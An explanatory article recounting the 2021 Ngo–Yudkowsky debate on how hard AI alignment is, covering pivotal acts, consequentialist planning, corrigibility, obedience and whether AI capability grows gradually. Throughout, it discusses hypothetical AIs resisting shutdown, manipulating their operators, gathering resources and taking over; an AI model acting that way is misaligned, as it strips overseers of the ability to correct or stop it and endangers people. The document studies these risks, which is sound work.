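# Richard Ngo's view of how hard AI alignment is, after his 2021 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky

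## What were Ngo and Yudkowsky arguing about?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue what its developers intend. People who work on it disagree widely about how hard it will be once someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. In September 2021 two of them, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, debated the question in three long online chats. Yudkowsky thought the problem was extremely difficult and that humanity was not on course to solve it. Ngo was more hopeful and much less certain. He wrote up his position later that month, and it came out in December 2021 as "Ngo's view on alignment difficulty", with comments from other people.

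### The two men and the chats

Yudkowsky is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. According to Transformer's *Book Review* of a book he later co-wrote, he started his career trying to build AGI, came to think it could be very hard to control and perhaps deadly, and turned to making AI safe and warning people about it. By 2021 he had been arguing about AI in public for more than a decade, including in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how quickly it would improve.

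Ngo had worked at companies that were building AI. Six months after the debate, Filan (2022) introduced him in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* as a researcher on AI governance and forecasting at OpenAI who had been a research engineer at DeepMind and had designed a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals.

Ngo already took the danger seriously. A year before the debate, dissatisfied with the existing arguments, he tried to make the most compelling case he could in *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020). His "second species" argument was that people control the world because of their intelligence, so if they build something more intelligent that does not want to obey them, they may end up as only the second most powerful species on Earth. The introduction breaks this into four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves; those AIs will be autonomous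 agents with large-scale goals; those goals will conflict with ours; and the AIs will therefore gain control of humanity's future. Ngo thought there was a significant chance of all this without a concerted effort to prevent it. His plan was to aim for aligned AGIs that are better than people at safety and governance research, and until then to keep control by using transparent systems in constrained ways. Much of what he said in the chats builds on that plan.

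The chats took place on 5, 8 and 14 September 2021, on a Discord server that MIRI had set up for them. Each lasted more than three hours, including breaks. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, moderated, and a few other people read along and commented. (Soares co-wrote the book mentioned above, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which MIRI announced in 2025.) After each of the first two chats, Ngo summarized both sides in a shared document, and Yudkowsky corrected the wording. Rob Bensinger then edited and posted the logs, according to his sequence page, *2021 MIRI Conversations*. MIRI describes the logs as deliberately raw, and both men do change their phrasing halfway, drop threads and sometimes talk past each other.

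Yudkowsky noticed one reason he and Ngo talked past each other. In a preface to the first log, written after they had finished, he said that he had come with things he wanted to say while Ngo had come with questions, so he can seem to be dodging them. He also asked readers not to summarise any one point as his main or key idea, because what he talks about depends on what the other person doubts, and he can spend hours on an idea that isn't especially central to his own view.

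### The argument from pivotal acts

Ngo began by asking what kinds of AI Yudkowsky had in mind when he called alignment difficult. Yudkowsky replied with an argument about what people would need an AI to do. Laid out in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. Once AGI exists and its builders could scale it up to dangerous levels, there will be, at best, a period of three months to two years in which only a few actors have it. Those few could agree not to scale it to the point where it destroys the world.
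2. After that, too many actors will have it, and one of them will turn it up too far. So before the period ends somebody has to use an early AGI to do something that stops this from happening. Yudkowsky calls such a deed a pivotal act.
3. No deed within the reach of unaided people seems to be enough. If there were one, people could go and do it today. The act therefore needs a very powerful AI.
4. That AI has to perform the act without killing everybody, which means its developers must have aligned it well enough for at least this one job.
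5. They have to manage this on the first try, because at that level of ability a single mistake is fatal and nobody is left to learn from it.

Yudkowsky's stock example of a pivotal act is to build tiny self-replicating machines that spread through the open air and melt every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train and run large AI models. He said he did not plan to do this. He uses the example to show roughly how much power he thinks the job takes and how far outside acceptable politics it lies. He did not think it was the easiest act to align, because the machines would run into endless complications in the open world, and the AI would have to handle each one as its makers wished. He had another act in mind that he thought would be easier to align, but he did not name it because it was just as unacceptable politically.

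Yudkowsky's standard for "aligned well enough" was low. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he wrote that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought developers were not on course to meet even that standard. Critics who say that AI doesn't need to be perfectly aligned are therefore not disagreeing with him.

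Yudkowsky also did not think the problem was unsolvable in principle. When Ngo summarised him as believing that our alignment techniques "will not be good enough", he objected that this amounted to lying down to die, and accepted the sentence only with "on our current trajectory" added. He imagined a textbook sent back from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple methods that turn out to work. With that book, he said, one could build a superintelligence that believed two plus two made five. He is pessimistic because we don't have the textbook, and have too little time and too few attempts to work out those methods ourselves.

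Several steps in the argument are open to question. It assumes that people will go on improving AI until they reach AGI, a premise that Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, put first in his summary of the debate in the Alignment Newsletter's *Disagreements between alignment "optimists" and "pessimists"* (2022). The claim that only a very powerful AI could end the danger seems easier to dispute. Nobody can end it today, but someone might be able to with the help of an AI only somewhat better than people, or in a world much more frightened of AI. Ngo explored both possibilities. He suggested monitoring every AGI project closely enough that the United States and China could work together without each fearing that the other was secretly racing, or producing evidence of the danger strong enough to scare world leaders into slowing down. Yudkowsky replied that the monitoring was either politically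 impossible or too weak to work, and asked why people shouldn't do it now if it were possible, since the AI would be doing so little of the work. He also thought that arguments compelling enough to scare world leaders would amount to superhuman manipulation, about the worst domain in which to attempt alignment.

Yudkowsky's question about why people don't do it now has some force against a plan that needs only willing governments, but less if governments become more willing as AI advances. Ngo expected people to take AGI much more seriously by then. He also said the framing "builds in doom by default", since it assumes that the world is lost unless somebody does something drastic. He still agreed to work within it to keep the conversation on one subject.

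### Where Ngo started from

Ngo agreed at the outset that it "seems very difficult" for people to align arbitrarily capable AIs. He was more optimistic than Yudkowsky because he thought people might never face that version of the problem, since at some point AIs would be doing most of the work. Yudkowsky said that optimists usually have a particular method in mind and have missed a hard step in it. Ngo answered that he had no such method, but was "fairly uncertain over a broad range of possibilities" for how hard alignment would turn out to be. He thought the evidence of the previous decade pointed towards the easier end.

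Yudkowsky defended a fairly confident forecast of failure on the present course. Ngo only had to show a decent chance that this forecast was wrong, and he made no matching forecast of success. He therefore had less to prove, but his position also left Yudkowsky with little to attack. In the third chat, Yudkowsky complained that they had become too general and should start from specific ideas. Ngo also worried about risks other than alignment. When Filan asked how much of the problem was alignment, Ngo attributed roughly half of his worry about existential risk to it, a quarter to governance failures connected with alignment, and a quarter to misuse and to conflicts that new technology might spark.

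When Ngo was in effect asked for a pivotal act of his own, he proposed having an AI make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that this would require a better-aligned AI than other pivotal acts would, and that anyone able to do it safely should do something easier first. He said that an AI that designs nanotechnology is already lethally dangerous, and that one that solves alignment is more dangerous because it has to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo immediately said that his own view depended on this point. Over the rest of the chats, he argued that an AI might become very good at research while still having little drive to pursue goals in the world.

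### Consequentialist, agentic, corrigible

*Consequentialism* was one of the terms Ngo and Yudkowsky used to discuss what makes a mind dangerous. They meant choosing actions or plans by searching for ones that bring about a certain outcome, not the ethical theory. In their second chat, they discussed a cat hunting a mouse. If the mouse runs left instead of right, the cat moves differently and still catches it, so the cat must somehow be selecting movements for where they lead. Yudkowsky called the cat a baby consequentialist. The part of its brain that recognises the mouse probably does little searching of this kind. People do more of this searching than cats, since they can picture a plan for a situation they have never met, and Yudkowsky thought this was part of the reason "humans have spaceships and cats do not". The worry about AI is that a strong enough search for almost any outcome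 will also find ways to deal with people who might interfere.

Ngo used the word *agentic* for a mind that has large-scale motivations and can pursue them over long periods. Running a company takes a lot of agency, because a chief executive has to remember the company's goals, keep wanting them, and act consistently for years. Ngo thought mathematics took much less and was closer to recognising patterns. Yudkowsky replied that mathematics is full of goals too, since people prove small theorems on the way to large ones, but he accepted that someone could plausibly build a superhuman theorem-prover that was not agentic.

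A *corrigible* AI is willing to let people correct it, redirect it or shut it down. Suppose a passenger gives a taxi driver an address. A capable driver who meets a closed road finds another way there. If the passenger then says "stop here", a corrigible driver stops instead of treating the passenger as another obstacle. Soares made the same point by comparing a plan to a laser aimed at a narrow, distant target. To hit the target, the laser has to refocus its beam in fog and redirect it when it meets a mirror. Switching the AI off is like scattering the beam, and changing its goals is like putting up a mirror. A corrigible AI has to correct for every disturbance except these.

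Yudkowsky liked the analogy because it conveyed why he thinks corrigibility runs against the nature of a powerful planner and can't simply be added on. He said that a roomful of people at a workshop had spent several days trying to describe a system that would let its operators shut it down without steering them into doing so, and that others had rejected every proposal. The strength of this evidence depends on how well such exercises carry over to real systems. Yudkowsky acknowledged that they require people to think about an agent that weighs outcomes by explicit numbers, and listeners tended to answer that they would build some other sort of agent. He thought they were missing that whatever made the other agent good at its job would bring back the same difficulty.

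By the third chat, the disagreement had narrowed. Ngo and Yudkowsky both accepted that a highly consequentialist AI would be very dangerous. Ngo doubted that they could learn much from this one idea about the period before such AIs arrive, when messier and less single-minded systems might already be doing useful work. Soares suggested that the dispute was mainly about whether thinking that is not yet frightening could end the dangerous period.

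### The write-up

Ngo said during the third chat that the format was giving diminishing returns and that he would want to change it before going on. He had spent most of his time trying to clarify what Yudkowsky believed and made few claims of his own. He had also avoided geopolitics, partly because he felt less expert there and partly because it was more sensitive to discuss in public. On 25 September he posted a document that addressed both gaps. Yudkowsky commented on it, as did Carl Shulman, Beth Barnes and Jaan Tallinn, some of them on an earlier draft.

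In the write-up, Ngo starts by noting that by 2021 AI programs had mastered chess, Go, the video games StarCraft and Dota, and protein folding, while remaining far less general than people had expected such feats to require. He expects this pattern to continue until after AIs are superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research. He then argues that there is a continuous spectrum between memorising patterns and general intelligence, and defends this claim against the objection that there was an apparent leap from chimpanzees to humans.

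Next he lists three methods for training AGI. One is learning from large bodies of text, code and video. The other two are forms of reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. "Task-based" RL rewards an AI for doing well on bounded tasks, and "open-ended" RL rewards it for achieving long-term goals in rich environments. Most of the probability he assigns to catastrophe comes from AGIs trained mainly by open-ended RL. He thinks open-ended RL is a long way off, and he expects task-based RL to have changed the situation considerably by then.

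The last part is about governments. Ngo proposes "competent power" as a rough measure of how much effective effort governments put into a problem, and uses it to rank past efforts, from the bans on chemical and biological weapons up to the Second World War. He then uses this scale to guess how much effort it would take to restrict AI or run a joint American and Chinese project, and how much governments are likely to make. He ends by rating the risk from AI higher than he did before the debate.

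## Could an AI surpass people without pursuing goals of its own?

Ngo's proposal to have AIs do alignment research depends on AIs becoming good enough at research to help before they become inclined and able to take over. He thought this order was plausible because people and neural networks acquire their abilities so differently.

### What training rewards

Humans evolved in harsh environments where, as Ngo put it, they had to "run around surviving all day" instead of solving mathematics problems. They lived in groups that rewarded members for gaining power, and Ngo thought wanting to take over the world was much like wanting to take over the tribe. Their genes also carry very little of what their parents learned, so each person has to relearn it. Ngo called this the genomic bottleneck and argued that it made people better at unfamiliar tasks, and so more agentic, than they would otherwise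 have been. He and Yudkowsky agreed about the bottleneck and about the effect of having to survive.

A network that developers train on science or mathematics gets much less of this pressure. Natural selection also did very little to make people good at science, so an AI should have plenty of room to surpass them. Ngo inferred that an AI as good as Einstein at science would be significantly easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. He pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do some reasoning but had little agency and became incoherent when it ran for long. He added that he would be significantly less optimistic if language models had needed training in complex RL environments before they could reason.

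Yudkowsky replied that these abilities have more in common than people realise. If developers train an AI to drive red cars and never show it a blue one, it will still be able to drive blue cars, because nearly everything it has learned carries over. They might get it to refuse blue cars, but they can't expect a very good driver of red cars to be unable to drive them. He thought research and taking over the world were related in this way. People prove theorems with brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and dealing with other people, so an AI that learns to prove theorems in a general enough way may be close to handling tools and people too. Yudkowsky thought that somebody with enough understanding could build a red-car driver that was hopeless with blue cars, but he expected the first one that training produced to drive both.

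Yudkowsky also said that people who don't know what two abilities share will overestimate how easily one can exist without the other. Ngo saw an opposite bias, in which people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed. For example, he said, someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would assume that any creature that can see can also hear.

Ngo and Yudkowsky made more progress on how much agency scientific research requires. Yudkowsky gave three reasons why science is more dangerous than proving theorems: people have to understand and judge the results, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it may have to design experiments, which is already a kind of planning. Ngo thought these were matters of degree, since a file of particle collider results is very different from the sights and sounds reaching a body that has to move around. Yudkowsky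 accepted that an AI would be safer if it only analysed data it hadn't helped collect than if it ran its own experiments, but he couldn't think of a pivotal act that required only that kind of analysis.

Ngo then imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might be excellent at interpreting the results and still forget what it was doing after a week, because nothing in its training had rewarded a long memory. As Yudkowsky remembered it, the language model Transformer-XL was trained on about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase, and would have been only a little surprised by a hundredfold one. That weakens his example, since a hundred times a few hours is more than a week.

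Ngo also proposed measuring the risk by asking how much extra reward an AI that designs nanotechnology would get from modelling people, compared with becoming a better engineer. If modelling people added very little, training shouldn't push the AI towards it. Yudkowsky replied that nobody's ancestors had more children because they built nuclear power plants. Natural selection favoured making handaxes and scheming, and the same genes turned out to be good for building nuclear plants too. Ngo said this happened only because each generation had to learn afresh, and they didn't pursue the point further. His answer explains why human abilities spread so far beyond their original use, but it is less reassuring about AI. Developers want systems that pick up new tasks from a few examples, so they have their own reasons to train for the flexibility that people gained from having to relearn things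 each generation.

### A planner for imaginary situations

In the second chat, Ngo tried to separate being able to plan from having aims. Imagine an AI that takes a description of a situation and a goal, and returns a plan that would get from one to the other. Somebody describes an invented city with an epidemic, and the AI explains how to end it. To do this well it has to work out what various measures would lead to and pick the ones that succeed. But there is no such city, and the AI isn't trying to change anything. Ngo later put the distinction as a formula:

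consequentialism = problem-solving skills + using those skills to choose actions which achieve goals

Ngo's planner has the skills but doesn't use them to get anything for itself. An AI that chose its words to bring about some result would have the skills and use them for its own ends.

Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner was possible in principle and might be somewhat safer, but he doubted that training would produce one. Natural selection rewarded reproduction without making creatures that explicitly aim to reproduce as much as possible. Developers could likewise reward plans for imaginary situations and get an AI that cared about something else. He also argued that a plan that would kill its readers in the imaginary situation might kill the people reading it in the real one. And if somebody typed a description of the actual world, the planner would become the dangerous AI everyone was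 worried about, without any internal change. Soares pointed out that many readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a difference but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from acting.

Soares explained in his notes why a plan can be dangerous no matter who writes it. Suppose a plan for founding a company succeeds almost every time anyone follows it. To be that reliable, it must include ways to deal with whatever competitors do, perhaps including superhumanly good ways to find and exploit their psychological weaknesses. The people following the plan may not know what it will lead to.

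In January 2022, *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Raemon, 2022) reconstructed a conversation with alignment researcher John Wentworth about Yudkowsky's argument. Soares raised a further problem in a comment on the post. He argued that nobody can write out a complete plan for a long scientific project, because each experiment could come out several ways and each result calls for a different next step, so the list of branches soon becomes impossibly long. A plan of manageable size therefore has to include something that does the reasoning along the way. If that something is another AI, people must again ask whether they can trust it.

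Having people read the plans and throw out the bad ones may not work if good plans are very rare. In Raemon's account, Wentworth argues that nearly all plans that would cure cancer involve gathering resources, and that most ways of doing so are bad for people. In the comments, Jacob Steinhardt replied that good plans could be very rare without being very hard to find. Picking out a good plan takes log₂(100), or about 7 bits, if one in a hundred is good, and about 33 bits if one in ten billion is. That is only about five times as much information, and a network trained to imitate human judgements could supply it. Oliver Habryka objected that at ten hours per plan, people would need about 100,000 years to read the hundred million plans it might take to see one good example. Steinhardt answered that they could start by ranking bad plans against each other and have the AI move towards the better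 ones, as researchers had done when they taught an AI to do a backflip. Ranking seems to answer the objection about rarity, but it doesn't help when people prefer the wrong plan, which is more likely with a scheme to cure cancer than with a backflip.

Ngo did not expect the planner to be completely harmless, and he asked whether developers could train an AI to spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. The split was a rough description of how the AI would behave after training, not a division into separate parts. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that designs nanosystems and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal, and that the share would have to be so small that the AI never finished the thought. Ngo also suggested letting the AI give only a short outline of its plan. Yudkowsky said that he could write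 a program that printed "Hey Richard, go save the world!" and it would be perfectly safe. He thought the danger came from how hard a plan is to think of, so shortening the text would make no difference.

The reply about 1% is convincing for an AI that can design nanosystems, but weaker for the AIs Ngo had in mind, which are only somewhat better than people. In his summary of the debate, Shah (2022) argued that a plan people carry out themselves can cause extinction only if it is complicated enough that they don't notice where it leads. He thought there was a non-trivial chance that precautions of this kind would keep working up to the level of intelligence that a pivotal act requires.

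### Obedience and shutdown

Ngo also hoped that AIs would help because they were obedient. If developers trained an AI on a lot of data rewarding obedience, he expected obedience to constrain it about as strongly as the survival instinct constrains people. People override that instinct fairly often, but he thought that obedience this strong would be a pretty good starting point.

Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo meant an instinct for obedience as strong as the human instinct to maximise "inclusive genetic fitness", roughly the number of copies of one's genes that reach later generations. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness throughout human evolution, yet people have no such instinct. They have desires that correlated with fitness in the environment where they evolved. Yudkowsky expected training to likewise leave an AI with something that merely correlated with obedience. Ngo replied that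 our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly have made them pursue it. This seems a fair reply, because a language model does learn what obedience means. But it could know the meaning and still aim at something related, such as a high rating from whoever checks its work, a possibility Ngo raised himself.

Ngo had first made a broader claim, that it is fairly natural for minds to follow rules about conduct instead of pursuing outcomes. Yudkowsky asked why, in that case, a book of regulations is so much clumsier than a hunter-gatherer. Reality is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour. A hunter looks around and works out what to do. A rulebook that did as well would need a separate instruction for every situation the hunter might meet, too many for anyone to write or remember. Ngo accepted this and said his claim had been far too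 general, but he maintained that it wasn't clear why high-level goals about outcomes should be more natural than high-level goals about conduct. Jaan Tallinn added afterwards that people like others to follow rules, even at some loss of competence, because it makes them easier to trust. Yudkowsky thought an AI would learn to maximise paperclips much more easily than it would learn obedience. He offered to explain why at the next session, but that session began with another subject.

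Soares's laser analogy was partly an attempt to fill this gap. A laser is powerful because its light waves are in step, and a plan is powerful when its parts don't work against each other. Someone who trades five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges has lost an orange. As training removes mistakes like this, the AI comes to act as though it had consistent preferences. The mathematics doesn't determine what those preferences will be, but being switched off would usually keep the AI from satisfying them, so even an AI with no fear of death would tend to resist it.

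A weaker AI might not have the problem. Yudkowsky gave the example of a system that learns only from situations it has been in and can't imagine new ones. If its training never includes a shutdown, it never learns to avoid one. He meant this as an example of a solution that fails once an AI can plan ahead. Soares guessed that Ngo would take the analogy as a reason to save the world without lasers, using AIs more like GPT-3 or AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Soares didn't think such systems would be enough to save the world or destroy it, though he admitted that GPT had surprised him.

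### Ngo's second attempt

Ngo put the argument more sharply in his comments on Raemon's post. He took its case about curing cancer and substituted other tasks:

- beating a chess grandmaster
- writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers
- founding a billion-dollar company
- founding a ten-trillion-dollar company
- taking over the United States
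- solving alignment
- taking over the galaxy

The argument has the same structure for each task. It is clearly wrong about chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters without hurting anyone, and Ngo was willing to grant that it was right about the galaxy. So the argument alone can't show whether it holds for curing cancer or solving alignment. He also thought it suspicious that Yudkowsky drew the line just at tasks that most people can't do but Einstein can.

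One commenter suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Ngo agreed that this made sense but asked why the danger should begin at that level, rather than with tasks half or ten times as tricky. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued that a powerful general AI told to be the best at chess might gather resources and get rid of its opponents. Ngo agreed, since an AI that is already powerful and agentic is dangerous whatever the task, but said this didn't answer his question, which was how agentic the *first* AI able to do each task would be.

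Ngo's answer relied on comparative advantage. People took over the world without first proving the Riemann hypothesis, because human intelligence is better suited to building civilisations. An AI with a different history might do groundbreaking science while still being relatively bad at taking over. Ngo accepted that this stops helping once an AI is capable enough to take over easily, even if it is better at other things.

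By March 2022, when he spoke to Filan, Ngo stressed how much he agreed with Yudkowsky. General intelligence involves finding intermediate steps towards a goal, and an aligned AI has to do this with everything except people. Ngo said that this exception becomes less and less natural as the ability grows. He doubted only that this already applied to AIs somewhat better than people. By "aligned" he meant roughly obedient, in that the AI follows the intention behind an instruction and then comes back for another. He compared such AIs to dogs. In theory, breeders reward any trait that would help a dog take over the world, but in practice they have never pushed dogs' motivations in that direction.

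Filan raised what may be the hardest problem for this view: good alignment research requires reasoning about how to reach goals and understanding people well, and an AI might need only those two abilities to start manipulating people. Ngo agreed that nobody could just tell an AI to solve alignment. He hoped instead for AIs that worked on mathematical questions or helped people give better feedback to other AIs. Elsewhere in the interview, he criticised researchers who hope to build highly capable AIs that care only about the near future. He said that something in a highly competent system's training must have pushed it towards achieving things over long periods. That seems to count against his own example of the scientist who loses track after a week, at least if the scientist is supposed to make major discoveries.

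In November 2021, Shah sent Ngo and Yudkowsky a draft of his summary. The draft, which appears in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, describes Ngo as hoping for "narrow" AIs that do better alignment research, and says Yudkowsky finds this plausible but unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that it was "just not plausible". He argued that research good enough to save the world is lethally powerful work however the AI does it, and compared asking for a safe version to asking for "nonwet water". Ngo objected to the word "narrow". He said he meant any AI without world-destroying levels of intelligence and agency, and pointed out that humans have general intelligence but can't all destroy the world.

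In the published version, Shah attributes to Yudkowsky the view that AIs able to help with alignment research enough to make a difference are almost certainly already dangerous. Shah wished Ngo and Yudkowsky had spent more time on this claim. He expected AIs to move smoothly from shallow rules of thumb to deeper ones, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change at some point.

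## Does general intelligence develop gradually?

Ngo, like Shah, expected AIs to become more intelligent without any sudden change in how they think. He argued for this in the first half of the write-up, using the history of AI and then human evolution.

### Narrow successes

The write-up opens with the point that AIs had needed surprisingly little generality to succeed. Board games show this most clearly. People once considered chess the pinnacle of human reasoning. Then a program mastered it with an algorithm that is useless for almost anything else. Go required more flexible learning methods, but the programs that beat the best players could still only play Go.

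Ngo expected theorem-proving, programming and much scientific research to follow the same pattern. He also thought an AI might pass many versions of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation, while still being far from AGI.

Ngo assumed Yudkowsky would reject the forecast. Yudkowsky replied that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends". He was less happy with the idea of an AI designing nanomachinery that factories made of proteins could build. He considered that a different order of problem, and thought it no coincidence that it could lead to a pivotal act while proving the Riemann hypothesis could not. He also accepted only restricted versions of the Turing test, because in an unrestricted one the AI might have to convince an AGI judge that it was a different AGI. Ngo suggested grading the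 test by the judge's skill and hours of preparation, and by the ability of the people being imitated.

So Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed less than Ngo had supposed about which tasks AI would learn to do early. They still disagreed about what has to happen inside an AI before it can do the harder ones.

### From memorising to understanding

Ngo thought there was a continuous spectrum between memorising patterns and general intelligence, whereas he described Yudkowsky as seeing GPT-3 as a shallow memoriser of patterns. Ngo's reason was that an AI that has to memorise more and more patterns must start to understand them. For example, a network could store the answer for each of the 810,000 ways to pair one three-digit number with another, but a method for adding takes up far less room and also works on sums the network has never seen. Ngo argued that something similar happens with real-world patterns.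 The network has to represent them more abstractly and infer some parts from others, and so gradually builds a model of the world. He thought the range from less to more intelligent non-human animals showed what moving along this spectrum looks like.

Ngo admitted that he had adopted this position only after the GPT models appeared. His earlier view had been closer to Yudkowsky's, so he couldn't take much credit for a theory that fitted the models.

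Yudkowsky agreed that memorising more patterns requires understanding them more deeply, but said it didn't follow that GPT-like designs would keep getting deeper until they matched people, who generalise further from fewer examples. Earlier designs had struggled with deeper patterns, and the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, might too. In a further conversation about the write-up, he called GPT-3 some evidence against his own view, mostly because Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had more or less predicted it. But it didn't persuade him that developers could reach human ability just by making the same design much larger.

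Even if general intelligence lies on a spectrum, a single AI method may not be able to produce every level of it. Ngo took no strong position on how many new methods AI would need. He expected Yudkowsky to say that an AI that memorises patterns must change sharply before it can reason reliably about unfamiliar subjects, and to cite human evolution as evidence.

### The chimpanzee argument

Chimpanzees and humans have a recent common ancestor, yet only humans do science. This looks like a case of evolution suddenly finding a much better way to think. Ngo doubted it. Human and chimpanzee brains are very similar, and the two species have not been separate for long, so he thought a major new algorithm was unlikely. He preferred to explain the gap by three differences:

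- Humans have bigger brains.
- They have many small adaptations of motivation and attention, such as infants' focus on language and mimicry, which make them much better at learning from each other.
- They grow up in a rich culture. Barnes added that this includes deliberate teaching.

On this account, chimpanzees have fairly general intelligence, but it isn't aimed at the skills that make people economically useful. Ngo put this down mainly to the second difference. Knowledge builds up over generations only if each one copies the last accurately, and no animal before humans copied well enough. Animals therefore inherited little knowledge, so a talent for technology gave them little evolutionary advantage. That talent became much more valuable once culture began to accumulate. AIs learn from human language and culture from the start, so Ngo did not expect later systems to make a similar leap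 by acquiring them.

If he is right, human evolution gives less reason to expect a jump in AI. But Shulman suggested another reason there could be one. Small improvements in a skill can have very large effects when a task requires using it many times. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. An AI that gets each step wrong 1% of the time will get the whole argument right about once in 23,000 attempts. If its error rate falls to 0.1%, it will succeed more than a third of the time. Shulman thought such effects could matter in programming, engineering, management, strategy and persuasion, and that AIs might develop kinds of "super-culture" that don't work for humans.

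In the later conversation, Yudkowsky added that people can't join their brains together or make them larger, but developers might be able to run more and more of an AI. Ngo answered that it was quite difficult at the time to give a trained network more computing power while it was working. This has since become easier. In August 2026, Anthropic published the record of a mathematics session in which its language model, Claude, worked as a group of sub-agents under one coordinating session, with some of them acting as referees.

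Yudkowsky also expected AI to have thresholds. If human history depended on something as particular as culture, he said, people shouldn't assume that the history of AI will be smooth just because they don't know the details yet. Ngo replied that people will be there to do whatever AIs can't, which should smooth out AI's effects. Early humans had no other intelligent species to learn from. Ngo's reply is a reason to expect AI to change the world gradually, but it doesn't rule out a sudden change in what an AI can do.

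Ngo thought his explanation had an advantage over Yudkowsky's because it gave a mechanism. Yudkowsky had once criticised the futurist Ray Kurzweil for extending the trend in computing power without asking what drove it. Ngo said he was now making the same criticism of Yudkowsky, who seemed to be extrapolating from the gap between chimpanzees and humans without explaining it. Yudkowsky replied that he never sounded confident unless he thought he had a more detailed picture than the other person. He said he would not describe his picture in public, because a correct list of what GPT-like systems lacked would help people build AGI, and he didn't want to win the argument with an incorrect list. Ngo apologised for the inference and asked how they could continue without spreading dangerous information.

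Yudkowsky later suggested that learning almost any details of how intelligence works would shift Ngo's views in a predictable direction. Ngo said the opposite had happened to him. He had found the comparison with human evolution fairly compelling until he looked into the details. Yudkowsky may have good reasons for keeping his explanation secret, but other people can't give it much weight without seeing it.

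### Chimpanzee workers, chimpanzee scientists and question-answerers

The write-up uses three hypothetical cases to show what the argument implies.

In the first, chimpanzees have human-like motivations for cooperating and learning from others, and grow up in a culture as rich as a human one. Ngo thought they could then do a range of paid jobs, mostly manual labour but perhaps also operating machinery. He found the results from chimpanzees raised in human families, such as Washoe, moderately impressive but very uncertain, because people had tried it only a few times and had probably been too eager to see success. He also thought it fairer to compare ordinary chimpanzees with feral children than with people who had grown up in society, though abuse or disability may also have affected those children.

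The second case is a species with only a chimpanzee's general intelligence, but as well adapted to abstract thought as chimpanzees are to physical survival. It might have evolved somewhere that rewarded intellectual work above everything else. Ngo claimed this species would be superhuman at scientific research and could make progress in new fields, much as a chimpanzee can find its way through an unfamiliar forest. If Yudkowsky thought it would outdo a society of village idiots but not human scientists, he would have to explain why the gap between a village idiot and Einstein matters so much here when he usually treats it as small.

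Barnes suggested the gap might be larger than it looks. The best of a billion people who vary at random will be far above average, and a larger population will have more exceptional minds. Ngo thought people couldn't differ very much because they belong to one species and interbreed. Barnes answered that chance differences in development could still be large.

In the later conversation, Yudkowsky said he suspected that AIs without much general intelligence would get stuck below the level of the village idiot. Ngo called this a strong prediction. To test it, he proposed giving people at the tenth percentile of intelligence an economics textbook for a month, then asking them and GPT-3 the same questions. Yudkowsky thought the comparison was unfair because GPT-3 had learned from huge numbers of online arguments, not from a textbook. More importantly, he didn't think rearranging sentences about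 economics had much to do with science, however well an AI did it. In his view, even an AI that could hold its own against an economics professor might just be repeating arguments it had read. Ngo pointed out that this made it harder to find a test on which they would predict different results.

The third case is an AI trained only to answer questions, which it does as well as a person. Ngo thought that getting it to match people at real-world tasks without specific training would be more like teaching chimpanzees science than like teaching adults a new abstract subject. Its intelligence would be general, but its training would not have taught it to use that intelligence to influence the world.

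Barnes did not find this intuitive, since predicting the world and influencing it seem to have much more in common than science and life among chimpanzees. Ngo replied that Yudkowsky's position was too strong for Barnes's point to support it, and Barnes said the comment was meant only to disagree with Ngo. Yudkowsky, who had already used the example of red and blue cars to argue that abilities spread, asked what restricted set of questions could save the world without producing dangerously general machinery. Barnes's objection seems harder to answer than Yudkowsky's question, because an AI predicting how an experiment or a negotiation will go has to work out what different actions would lead to, and it needs the same knowledge to choose between them.

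### Trusting an abstraction too far

Ngo also objected more generally to how Yudkowsky reasoned. In the third chat, he said that Yudkowsky's early writings had relied too much on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and so gets better at improving it further. Developers then built powerful AIs without this process, by training large neural networks on many chips. Ngo suspected that Yudkowsky was now making the same mistake by relying on consequentialism to predict what would happen before highly consequentialist AIs existed.

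Yudkowsky replied that his arguments about self-improvement were still correct, but were about how an AGI could become far more capable, not how AI would reach human level. He had focused on answering Hanson and missed a more boring way for Hanson to be wrong, which was that AI could advance quickly just by getting bigger. He called this making a correct argument about the wrong subject. Ngo said the argument was incorrect if it relied on an unstated assumption that nothing else would make self-improvement less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that people should learn to state such assumptions.

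Ngo argued that the case for extinction also needed an assumption of this kind, and that another surprise like deep learning would make it harder to believe, even if nobody could say in advance what the surprise would be. Yudkowsky agreed that another revolution might well come before AGI, but thought that expecting it to bring the particular benefits Ngo wanted was like hoping to win the lottery because the first ball had come up 37. An unknown surprise makes a confident forecast less certain, but it could also make alignment harder.

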